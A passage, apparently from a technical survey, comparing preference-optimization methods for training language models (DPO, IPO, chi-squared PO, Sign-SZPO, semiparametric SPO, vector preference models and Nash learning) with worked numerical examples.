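More recent comparisons also found little difference between IPO and DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six penalty strengths and four learning rates for each of eight methods. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that summarised Reddit posts, IPO won 91.4% of comparisons with reference summaries and DPO 91.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, IPO scored 19.1% and DPO 19.0% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

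Whether a method compares the two responses' scores or pushes each score up or down separately had a larger effect. The four methods that compare scores, including IPO and DPO, reached between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter model, while the other four reached between 13.5% and 17.3%.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school maths problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each. IPO averaged 52.4% and DPO 49.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, uncorrected for the number of variants tested). The hinge loss averaged 49.9%, and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, averaged 50.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored higher than IPO, 83.9% to 81.4%. Li used default settings for every method, so tuning might have helped some of them.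 But maths problems have right answers, so if IPO's protection against near-certain preferences made a large difference, it would probably show up in these results.

The theory is correct about where DPO's loss leads if training continues indefinitely, but real training usually stops long before reaching that point. A developer who tunes the penalty strength and training length may already avoid most of the damage that IPO is designed to prevent.

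Researchers still build on IPO where a bounded objective is useful. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO to train language models against an adversary, and *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to training under constraints.

### Changing the price of a large move

DPO also assumes a particular relationship between the policy and the reward, which a developer can change without altering the link or the loss. If w is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO takes the reward to be τ log w plus a constant. This form follows from the KL penalty, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues is too weak to prevent overfitting. The paper's method, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces log w with w + log w and keeps the logistic model of choice.

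Suppose τ is 0.1, A is a response the reference policy almost never gives, and people's choices imply that A is worth 1 point more than B. If B's probability stays the same, DPO makes A 22,026 times as likely. With the new formula, w + log w has to rise by 10 from its starting value of 1, so A becomes only 8.8 times as likely. A few labels that favour an unusual response by chance therefore do much less harm. Huang and colleagues prove that the training data need to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match, rather than every policy training might reach.

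Unanimous pairs are still a problem after this change. The logistic link still requires an infinite difference in reward to fit them, and the policy can produce one by reducing B's probability to zero, because log w then falls without limit.

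## Learning when the curve is unknown

The methods so far fix a curve or a loss in advance, although there is little evidence about which curve people follow. Whether a developer can avoid this choice depends on how people's answers will be used. Picking the best of several finished responses requires only their order. Improving a policy whose results depend on chance requires knowing which of two policies does better on average. Spreading a limited amount of change over many responses requires knowing the relative sizes of the differences in reward. For each task, researchers have proposed a method that works without a known link.

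### Getting the order right

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often people will choose each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model often needs only to rank responses correctly. They call this goal order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, it requires

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

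for any two responses A and B with different rewards. The learned reward is then an increasing function of the true one, but its scale may be stretched or squeezed in places.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 11, 10 and 0. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The distorted scores don't change the choice here, because the best response still has the highest score.

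The distorted scores do make a difference if the developer uses them for ordinary RLHF training. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give each response and the penalty strength τ is 1. With the true rewards, the best policy gives the three responses, from best to worst, 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With the distorted scores, it gives them 73%, 27% and 0.001% of the time. Sun and colleagues limit their argument to settings such as sampling, where the system only has to find the best option.

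If the noise in the Bradley-Terry model comes from personal biases that vary between annotators, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses must follow a logistic distribution.

For order consistency, Sun and colleagues replace this condition with a much weaker one. The probability that an annotator picks the better response can be any increasing function of the difference in reward, as long as its values lie between 0.5 and 1. The logistic and Gaussian links both satisfy the weaker condition. If the better response in every pair gets more than half the votes, the ranking that agrees with the most labels in the long run is the true one, whatever the shape of the curve.

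Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of pairs the model orders correctly, but the proof requires nearly perfect labels. With one choice of its constants, the model is guaranteed to order at least 75% of pairs correctly if annotators are right at least 97% of the time on every pair and the model agrees with 99.75% of their labels. Real annotators disagree far too often to meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

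### Wins and losses as labels

Sun and colleagues use binary reward labelling, which splits each comparison into two separate training examples, whereas Bradley-Terry trains on pairs. The winner is labelled 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from each response alone, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward.

The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, people's preferences follow the logistic link, and each response meets the other two equally often. A beats B 73.1% of the time and C 88.1% of the time, so its overall win rate is 80.6%. The win rates of B and C are 50% and 19.4%. Converting these win rates to log-odds gives estimated rewards of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. These rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between them are 42% too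 large.

The method can fail if better responses tend to meet better opponents. Suppose people compare A only with a response worth 3, so that A wins 27% of the time, and compare B only with C, so that B wins 73% of the time. The classifier would then rank B above A. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for each opponent's strength, as a chess rating does, so it can avoid this mistake if other comparisons link the responses.

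The data rarely include enough comparisons to rate every response separately. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of competing chatbots. In the data they cite, 130 chatbots took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. A response in an RLHF dataset typically appears in just one comparison, so the reward model has to predict the response's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response.

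Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward, up to a constant, if people follow the Bradley-Terry model. They object to the model because it solves a harder problem than picking the best response requires.

### More than 12,000 runs

To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%, and how they chose which responses to compare. They ran each setup five times, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

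The researchers compared a Bradley-Terry model with two classifiers. One used the same kind of small neural network as the Bradley-Terry model, and the other used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. An existing reward model replaced the annotators. In each test, a language model generated 500 responses to a prompt, the newly trained reward model selected one, and the existing reward model scored it.

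The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry model, and did so at every dataset size. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, though the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results are useful for best-of-N sampling, but they are not evidence that people depart from the logistic curve. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the size of the difference in reward, so Bradley-Terry had the right link in every run. The classifiers' advantage must have come from something else, such as how each method handles noisy labels and limited data. The test also scored only the choice of the best response, so a model could get the sizes of the differences wrong without lowering its score.

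The same study found that developers may benefit from comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to label correctly. Suppose the quality of responses to a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the average quality for each prompt also has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. An annotator who follows the logistic with β = 1 will then correctly label about 72.5% of same-prompt pairs and 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs.

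In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were chosen to be similar (the middle two of ten). Same-prompt labels then often produced a reward model of little use. With the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs neither helped much nor did obvious harm. A program with a numerical score for every response can easily compare responses to different prompts, but a person may not be able to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes.

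Pairs of segments with very different rewards suit a method that only needs the right order, because people mislabel them less often. But they are a poor guide to the size of the difference, because the preference probability saturates. The best pairs to show people therefore depend on how the developer will use the reward.

### Voting on a direction

Order consistency is not enough when a policy's outcome depends on chance, as in the earlier risky-action example, because the developer wants the highest average return. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) presents a method that improves a policy from comparisons without a known link or a reward model. The method is zeroth-order, meaning it tries small random changes and observes their effect instead of calculating a gradient.

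Each round has five steps.

1. Draw a random direction v, which has one number for each of the policy's parameters, and add μv to the parameters to get a slightly changed policy. The number μ sets the size of the change.
2. Run the current policy and the changed policy, and collect N pairs of batches. Each batch contains D trajectories from one policy.
3. For each pair, ask a judge which batch has the higher average return.
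4. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
5. Move the current policy's parameters a small distance along v if the changed policy won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

To see why this works, suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y. Its average return rises by 3 for each unit of x and by 1 for each unit of y. If the random direction raises x by 0.5 and lowers y by 1, the return changes in proportion to 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The changed policy is better, so the method moves in that direction, although lowering y is a mistake. Another direction might raise x by 0.2 and y by 1, which also improves the return. Over many random directions the mistakes cancel out, and the average move raises x three times as much as y, which is the direction in which the return rises fastest.

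The vote shows whether a change helps but not how much. Zhang and Ying's earlier method, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), also tries random changes but estimates the size of the improvement. Several judges compare each pair of trajectories, and ZPG applies the inverse of the link to the share who prefer one over the other to get a difference in return. It then makes larger updates to the policy when the estimated improvement is larger.

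These estimates are wrong if the assumed curve is wrong. If the true curve is three times as steep as ZPG assumes, 95.3% of judges will prefer a trajectory that is 1 point better, and ZPG will estimate a difference of 3 points. The move is still in the right direction, but it is three times too large. Zhang and Ying describe ZPG with the wrong link as similar to Sign-SZPO with an uncontrolled learning rate.

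### What the convergence theorem says

Zhang and Ying assume that the judge's choices depend only on the difference between the two batches' average returns. The link can have any shape as long as it is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. The slope of the policy's average return must also change gradually as the policy's parameters change. The return can be any bounded function of the whole trajectory and need not be a sum of step rewards.

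Under these conditions, the policy approaches a point where no small change would improve it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average slope that remains is at most

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε].

Here d is the number of parameters, H is the length of an episode, T is the number of rounds, N is the number of comparisons per round, and F′(0) is the link's slope at zero. The quantity ε is the smallest difference in average return that the judge's choices reliably reveal. It is at most roughly H/√D, so it shrinks as the batches grow.

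Halving the √(H/T) term takes four times as many rounds, halving the term for voting error takes 16 times as many comparisons per round, and halving the bound on √ε takes batches 16 times as large. The result also guarantees only a stationary policy, which may be a local optimum rather than the global one.

If μ is too large, the slope at the current policy poorly predicts the effect of the change. If μ is too small, the two policies perform so similarly that judges can't tell which is better. The best value depends on the unknown link, so in practice the developer has to tune μ.

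### Tests with the wrong link

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper. Simulated judges followed either a logistic or a linear link. Three of the other methods assumed a logistic link in both cases: ZPG, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and a reward model combined with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An evolution strategy, which adopts a changed policy whenever the judges prefer it, needed no link. The table shows the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

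| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With logistic judges, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. With linear judges, ZPG's return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on each. This put Sign-SZPO clearly ahead on HalfCheetah, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped on Hopper.

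The wrong link may not explain all of ZPG's decline. The evolution strategy assumes no link, yet its return on Hopper fell by 415 when linear judges replaced the logistic ones. One possible reason is that the linear judges were noisier on close pairs. At zero, their curve was two thirds as steep as the logistic judges' curve on HalfCheetah and four fifths as steep on Hopper.

The votes in these tests were also unusually reliable. In each round, 101 simulated judges voted on one pair of trajectories. On HalfCheetah, when one trajectory is 300 points better than the other, a linear judge picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 such judges picks it 99.9% of the time. The policies had only about 6,000 parameters and were first trained to imitate an expert, so the tests are weak evidence about training a large language model from scattered human answers.

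In another test, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid where random disturbances often changed its actions. With logistic judges, Sign-SZPO performed almost as well as the best other method. With linear judges, it learned much faster than ZPG, although both reached a similar return. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the policy improved faster when each round had more comparisons, as the theorem predicts.

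### When the better policy loses the vote

A majority vote can favour the worse policy when returns are random. Suppose a steady policy always returns 1, while a risky policy returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The risky policy's average return is 1.2, so it is the better policy.

In a single comparison under the logistic, the risky trajectory wins 26.9% of the time if it returns 0 and 88.1% of the time if it returns 3. Its overall chance of winning is

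0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.514.

The vote therefore favours the right policy, but only just. If the curve is three times as steep, the two probabilities are 4.7% and 99.8%, and the overall chance falls to

0.6 × 0.047 + 0.4 × 0.998 = 0.427.

The risky policy now loses most comparisons because it usually returns less than 1, and when it returns much more, a steep curve raises its probability of winning only slightly. Collecting more comparisons makes the error more likely. The risky policy wins a majority of 11 comparisons about 31% of the time, a majority of 101 about 7% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

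ZPG would get this case right if it were given the curve and had enough judges for each pair. It would convert the choice rates into differences of −1 and 2, whose average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, the true difference. Sign-SZPO doesn't need the curve, but it can't recover these differences. The problem doesn't arise with a linear link, because win rates then track average returns.

Sign-SZPO addresses this by having judges compare batches of trajectories. Averaging over a batch brings its return closer to the policy's true average, so rare large returns count in proportion to their size. The table shows how often the risky policy wins.

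| Trajectories in each batch | Logistic | Three times as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 55% | 61% |
| Very many | 55% | 65% |

Batches of two are enough to correct the vote in this example. When large returns are rarer, the batches have to be bigger. With large batches, a steep curve becomes an advantage because it makes the vote more decisive.

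Comparing batches is demanding for a human judge, who with batches of ten has to watch ten clips from each policy, estimate how good each clip is, and compare the two averages. If the judge instead pairs up the clips and counts which policy wins more often, the risky policy wins about 40% of the pairs and the original error returns. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that most people may not average large batches accurately, and that smaller batches are therefore preferable.

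Asking more people about each pair is easier, but it does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Under the ordinary logistic, 51% of individual votes favour the risky policy. If 101 people vote on each pair of single trajectories and only the majority counts, the risky policy wins nearly every pair in which it returns 3 and loses nearly every pair in which it returns 0. It therefore wins only about 40% of pairs. Pooling the individual votes across all pairs would avoid this.

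The main robot experiments used batches of one trajectory and a majority vote of 101 judges, the setup most prone to this error. The error probably did not arise there because the robots' environments are mostly deterministic, as Zhang and Ying note. In a task with rare, large gains or losses, the method could steadily make a policy worse.

### Fitting the curve along with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the link in the model but lets the data determine its shape. The approach comes from econometrics, where researchers have estimated choice models with unknown links since the 1970s. Those researchers usually wanted to measure how much particular factors affect people's choices, whereas Kallus wants to find the best policy, which does not always require a full description of those choices.

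The developer limits how far the policy may move from its reference, measured by the KL divergence or a similar quantity, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. The best policy has the same form as in DPO, so the difference in reward between A and B equals τh, where h is again how much training has shifted the log-odds of producing A rather than B.

In DPO the developer chooses τ, but here τ takes whatever value makes the policy move exactly as far as the limit allows. If people's choices follow an unknown link F, then

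P(A over B) = F(τh) = G(h),

where G is another unknown increasing function. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, h. DPO is the case in which G is logistic with a known steepness.

The scale of the reward no longer matters. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give two responses, and the limit on KL divergence is 0.111. The best policy then gives the better response 73.1% of the time. This corresponds to τ = 1 if the rewards differ by 1, and to τ = 2 if they differ by 2. The policy is the same in both cases, so the learner does not need to find out which is true and can treat the unknown τ as part of the unknown curve.

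The relative sizes of the differences still matter when there are three or more responses. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. If a policy can move only a fixed amount, the order alone does not determine how much of that movement should go into favouring A over B and how much into favouring B over C.

### Measuring with an unmarked ruler

When each prompt has only two possible responses, people's choices aren't enough to determine both the size of a difference in reward and the shape of the curve. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the difference could be large and the curve gentle, or the difference small and the curve steep. The same is true of every other prompt, so we can't use the data to compare differences across prompts.

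A third response helps identify the curve because differences in reward add up. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. If one increasing curve applies to both pairs, the two differences are equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large, whatever the curve's shape. If 88% of people prefer A to C, then 88% corresponds to a difference of two units, where 73% corresponds to one. Each new chain of responses adds another known point on the curve.

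Kallus turns this into a proof. Suppose two sets of differences both fit the data, and an increasing function m converts one set into the other. Because differences add along a chain, m must satisfy

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions with this property have the form m(u) = au, so the two sets differ only in scale. Squaring positive differences, for example, would fail because it would leave a difference of 1 unchanged but turn a difference of 2 into 4, while two differences of 1 add up to only 2.

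The argument requires that, for every difference that can occur, there are also responses that extend it by each of a range of small amounts. Three responses would fix only a few points on the ruler and leave the curve between them unknown. Most responses in an RLHF dataset appear in only one comparison, so the language model has to infer these relationships by generalising across prompts and responses, and the result depends on how well it does so.

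### Three learners

Kallus proposes three ways to train a policy with an unknown link.

For each candidate policy, **Profiled SPO (PSPO)** finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels, then selects the policy with the best fit. Suppose five comparisons, sorted by h from lowest to highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the first response won. The best increasing curve gives them probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. In practice, training alternates between refitting this curve and adjusting the policy. This is difficult because small changes in the policy can change the fitted curve abruptly. Kallus proves that the exact version approaches the best policy as the data grow, but does not prove how quickly.

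**Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO)** estimates the curve at each value of h by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values, which gives a smoother target. An error in the estimated curve has only a second-order effect on the policy, so halving the error cuts its effect to about a quarter. But because the estimated curve doesn't have to be increasing, a policy with every preference reversed can fit the data equally well. The last step is therefore to check whether higher values of h go with more wins, and to flip the sign if they don't.

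**Ranking SPO (RSPO)** avoids estimating a curve by comparing one comparison with another. If a single increasing curve applies to all pairs, upsets should happen mainly when the difference is small. Let h₁ and h₂ be the policy's gaps in favour of the chosen responses in two comparisons. An upset has a negative gap. The practical version of this method uses the loss

log(1 + exp(−h₁ − h₂)).

If the gaps are 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and the loss is 0.13, because a small upset is compatible with a large correct prediction. If they are 1 and −3, the sum is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Kallus calls this version pairs-of-pairs DPO.

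RSPO is the simplest of the three to run, but it may need much more data. In one case Kallus works out for a flexible class of policies, halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. RSPO's guarantee covers exact ranking, but the practical version uses a logistic loss instead because it is easier to minimise.

All three guarantees assume that the best policy is among those the model can represent. If it isn't, each method tends towards its own best approximation, and these may differ. After training, the developer also has to rescale the policy to meet the limit on KL divergence. For a language model, Kallus does this approximately by blending the trained model's scores for each possible next token with those of the reference model.

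### A curve with a flat middle

Kallus tested the learners on simulated choices that followed the link

½σ(4(D − s)) + ½σ(4(D + s)),

where D is the difference in reward. At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic. As s grows, a flat region appears in the middle. At s = 1.5, a response that is better by 1 wins 56% of the time, and one that is better by 2 wins 94% of the time.

People would produce this curve if they followed the Rao-Kupper model of ties and picked at random whenever they saw no difference, which makes its shape more plausible. A learner that assumes an ordinary logistic with a steepness of 4 would convert those win rates into differences of 0.06 and 0.69. The larger difference would appear more than 11 times the size of the smaller one, when it is really twice the size.

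In the first experiment, each prompt had ten possible responses. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s rose, the reward of the policies trained by DPO fell steadily. Pairs-of-pairs DPO handled small departures from the logistic but also declined at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. OSPO did best at every value of s. PSPO did less well, but its performance stayed roughly level.

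The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and the simulated choices followed the same family of curves. The methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from it.

This time pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods, while results from PSPO and OSPO were noisy. PSPO and OSPO also needed a 5% share of a logistic curve mixed into their estimated one, partly to keep training stable. Kallus recommends reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. They show that a wrong link can harm DPO and that a learner can reduce the harm. The benefit on human data could be large or negligible, depending on how far real people's choices are from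 logistic, which the experiment did not measure.

### One reward, one curve

These methods leave the curve open but still assume that a single underlying reward explains people's choices, so none of them can represent preferences that form a cycle ("Cycles and divided populations: choices that one score cannot express").

The methods also assume that the same difference in reward produces the same choice probability for every pair. This could easily be false, because people may judge short factual answers much more reliably than long legal ones. A reward difference of 1 might then lead 95% of people to choose the better factual answer but only 73% to choose the better legal one.

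Order consistency still mostly holds here, because the better response gets most of the votes in each pair. Kallus's ruler fails, because a learner that fits one curve to all the data would infer a larger difference between the factual answers than between the legal ones. It would then move the policy too far on factual prompts and not far enough on legal ones. Kallus notes that if the curve can vary freely from pair to pair, and only has to equal one half at zero, choices generally reveal which response is better but not by how much.

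Sign-SZPO can choose the wrong direction. Suppose half the prompts are factual and half are legal, and judges compare single responses. A changed policy is better by 1 on every factual prompt and worse by 1.5 on every legal one, so it is worse by 0.25 on average. It wins 95% of the factual comparisons and 18% of the legal ones, or about 57% overall. The method would adopt the change because the judges are better at noticing the improvement than the larger loss.

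## Cycles and divided populations: choices that one score cannot express

If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their choices. With any increasing link that equals 1/2 at zero, the score differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero. This holds even if a method learns the link from data or uses scores that measure regret. Kaufmann and colleagues see this limitation as a decisive disadvantage of models based on a link function, because such cycles may occur in real feedback.

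### Where cycles come from

A majority can form a cycle even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose raters rank three responses as follows.

| Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 30% | C, A, B |
| 20% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

Then 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example with three people, in which each majority is two to one.

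One person's choices may also form a cycle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described choices among gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Some people chose the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal, but chose the better chance when they compared the gambles at the two ends of the range. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles occur but does not show how common they are. According to Munos and colleagues, researchers have long studied whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

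Most RLHF datasets can't be used to measure how often cycles occur. Detecting a cycle among three responses requires votes on all three pairs, and a response typically appears in only one comparison. It would also take many votes on each pair, because noise alone can create cycles. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and raters follow the logistic model exactly, one vote on each pair will form a cycle about 13% of the time.

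### What one score learns from a cycle

A Bradley-Terry model trained on cyclic choices still gives each response a score. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against responses drawn from the policy that generated the training responses. Its prediction errors for individual pairs cancel out in that average.

If raters compare the three pairs above equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.13, −0.13 and 0.

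| Pair | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 57% |
| B over C | 60% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 47% |

The model gets two of the three majorities wrong, but it gets the average win rates right, which are 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B.

These averages depend on how often people see each response. Suppose the language model generates C 60% of the time, and A and B 20% of the time each. If we count a response as tying with itself, B now wins 52% on average, C wins 50% and A wins 48%. A has fallen from first to last, although the raters' preferences are the same. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards depend on the sampling whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't match the preferences exactly. This is a particular problem when developers collect new comparisons during training, because the language model that generates the responses keeps changing.

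Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define Bradley-Terry scores differently, for leaderboards that rank language models. They choose the scores whose differences are closest, by least squares, to the log-odds of people's choices. In the example, the log-odds around the cycle are 0.847, 0.405 and 0.405. Their sum is about 1.66, but it would be zero under the Bradley-Terry model. The least-squares scores again put A first and B last.

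Their framework also allows other scores, such as rank centrality. It is based on a hypothetical rater who keeps switching between options and is more likely to move to an option that people prefer to the current one. An option's score is the share of time the rater spends on it in the long run. In the example, this puts C narrowly first, with 34.2% to A's 33.9%. Frauen and colleagues note that no ranking method is best by every standard, and the choice of standard matters when preferences form a cycle.

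### A vector for each response

To represent cycles, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for response A and (b₁, b₂) for response B, and

P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

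Three arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, can represent a cycle. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.866) and C is (−0.5, −0.866). The expression inside σ is then 0.866 for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Doubling the arrows' length raises this to 97%.

The full model gives each response several such pairs of numbers and adds up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds among k responses. The model processes each response only once. The main alternative, a network that reads two responses together, can also represent cycles, but it would have to read 4,950 pairs to compare 100 responses with one another. Its answer may also depend on which response comes first.

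Zhang and colleagues tested the method on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They switched criteria between pairs, so A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. The vector model predicted every test preference correctly in all four sets of cycles, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so the Bradley-Terry model could score at most 66.7%. The experiment shows that the vector model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, it doesn't show how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

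The vector model also did better on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, its average score was 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 91.9%, against 90.6%. The vector model's scores are for the best of four vector sizes, though every size had a higher average than Bradley-Terry.

Cycles probably don't explain these gains. RewardBench consists of separate pairs of responses, and a single score could in principle order every pair correctly. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for a network that reads both responses together. The network scored 94.8% on reasoning tasks, against 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry model built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the two differed by less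 than 2 points in every other category. Reasoning tasks are mostly maths and code, where cycles seem least likely. The network may do better on them because an error is easier to spot when two solutions are side by side.

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, and compared its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. After three rounds of their own training method with the larger preference models, the chatbot trained with vectors won 41.5% of comparisons and the one trained with Bradley-Terry won 38.6%. But the vector-trained chatbot's responses were 65% longer. After an adjustment for length, its score fell to 39.0% and the Bradley-Terry chatbot's rose to 40.4%. The adjustment also reversed the order with the smaller preference models.

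### A policy that no rival beats

A model that can represent cycles doesn't tell a developer which response to produce, because there may be no best one. Munos and colleagues propose training a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′),

where P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. This is a two-player game, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. The method, Nash learning from human feedback, differs from IPO, which trains against a fixed opponent.

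In the example, a policy that always produces A loses to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy produces A and B 25% of the time each and C 50% of the time. Against this mixture, A wins

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

of its comparisons. B and C also win exactly half, so no rival can do better than even.

In practice, each player's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which ensures that there is only one equilibrium. Finding it can be difficult because a policy that keeps improving against its latest version may move from A to C to B and back to A. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend. For the exact form of the algorithm, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T +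 1)), where τ is the penalty strength.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best Nash-MD policy beat a standard RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model in 94.3% of comparisons but beat the RLHF policy in only 14.8%. The researchers warn against using these results to compare Nash learning with RLHF, because the two relied on different learned models and the team did little tuning.

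Nash learning evaluates responses by win rate, which depends on the opponent, so it has no measure of how good a response is in itself. When preferences form a cycle, the policy must choose at random, so two users with the same question may get different answers. Nash learning doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium without a penalty is to produce that response every time.

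The greater flexibility need not require far more data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total shortfall over T rounds grows at most in proportion to log T, both for general preferences and for the Bradley-Terry model. The bound also grows with the variety of preference functions the learner considers, which can be greater for functions of two responses than for scores. Wu and colleagues call the understanding of general preference models preliminary.

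### A mild majority and a strong minority

In a divided population, a single score can mislead with only two responses and no cycle. Suppose 90% of raters value A 1 point more than B, while 10% value B 10 points more than A. Every rater follows the logistic. The share of choices that go to A is

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.658.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this scores A 0.65 higher than B. But the mean value of A minus B is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so B is better on average.

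A mixture of logistic choosers doesn't follow a logistic curve. In a chain of responses where every step is like the step from A to B, the majority loses 1 point at each step and the minority gains 10. The first response beats the second 65.8% of the time. If log-odds were additive, it would beat the eleventh 99.9% of the time, but it wins only 90% of the time because the minority almost never chooses it. A lapse rate of 20% would produce the same ceiling, so a developer could easily mistake the minority's strong preference for careless clicking.

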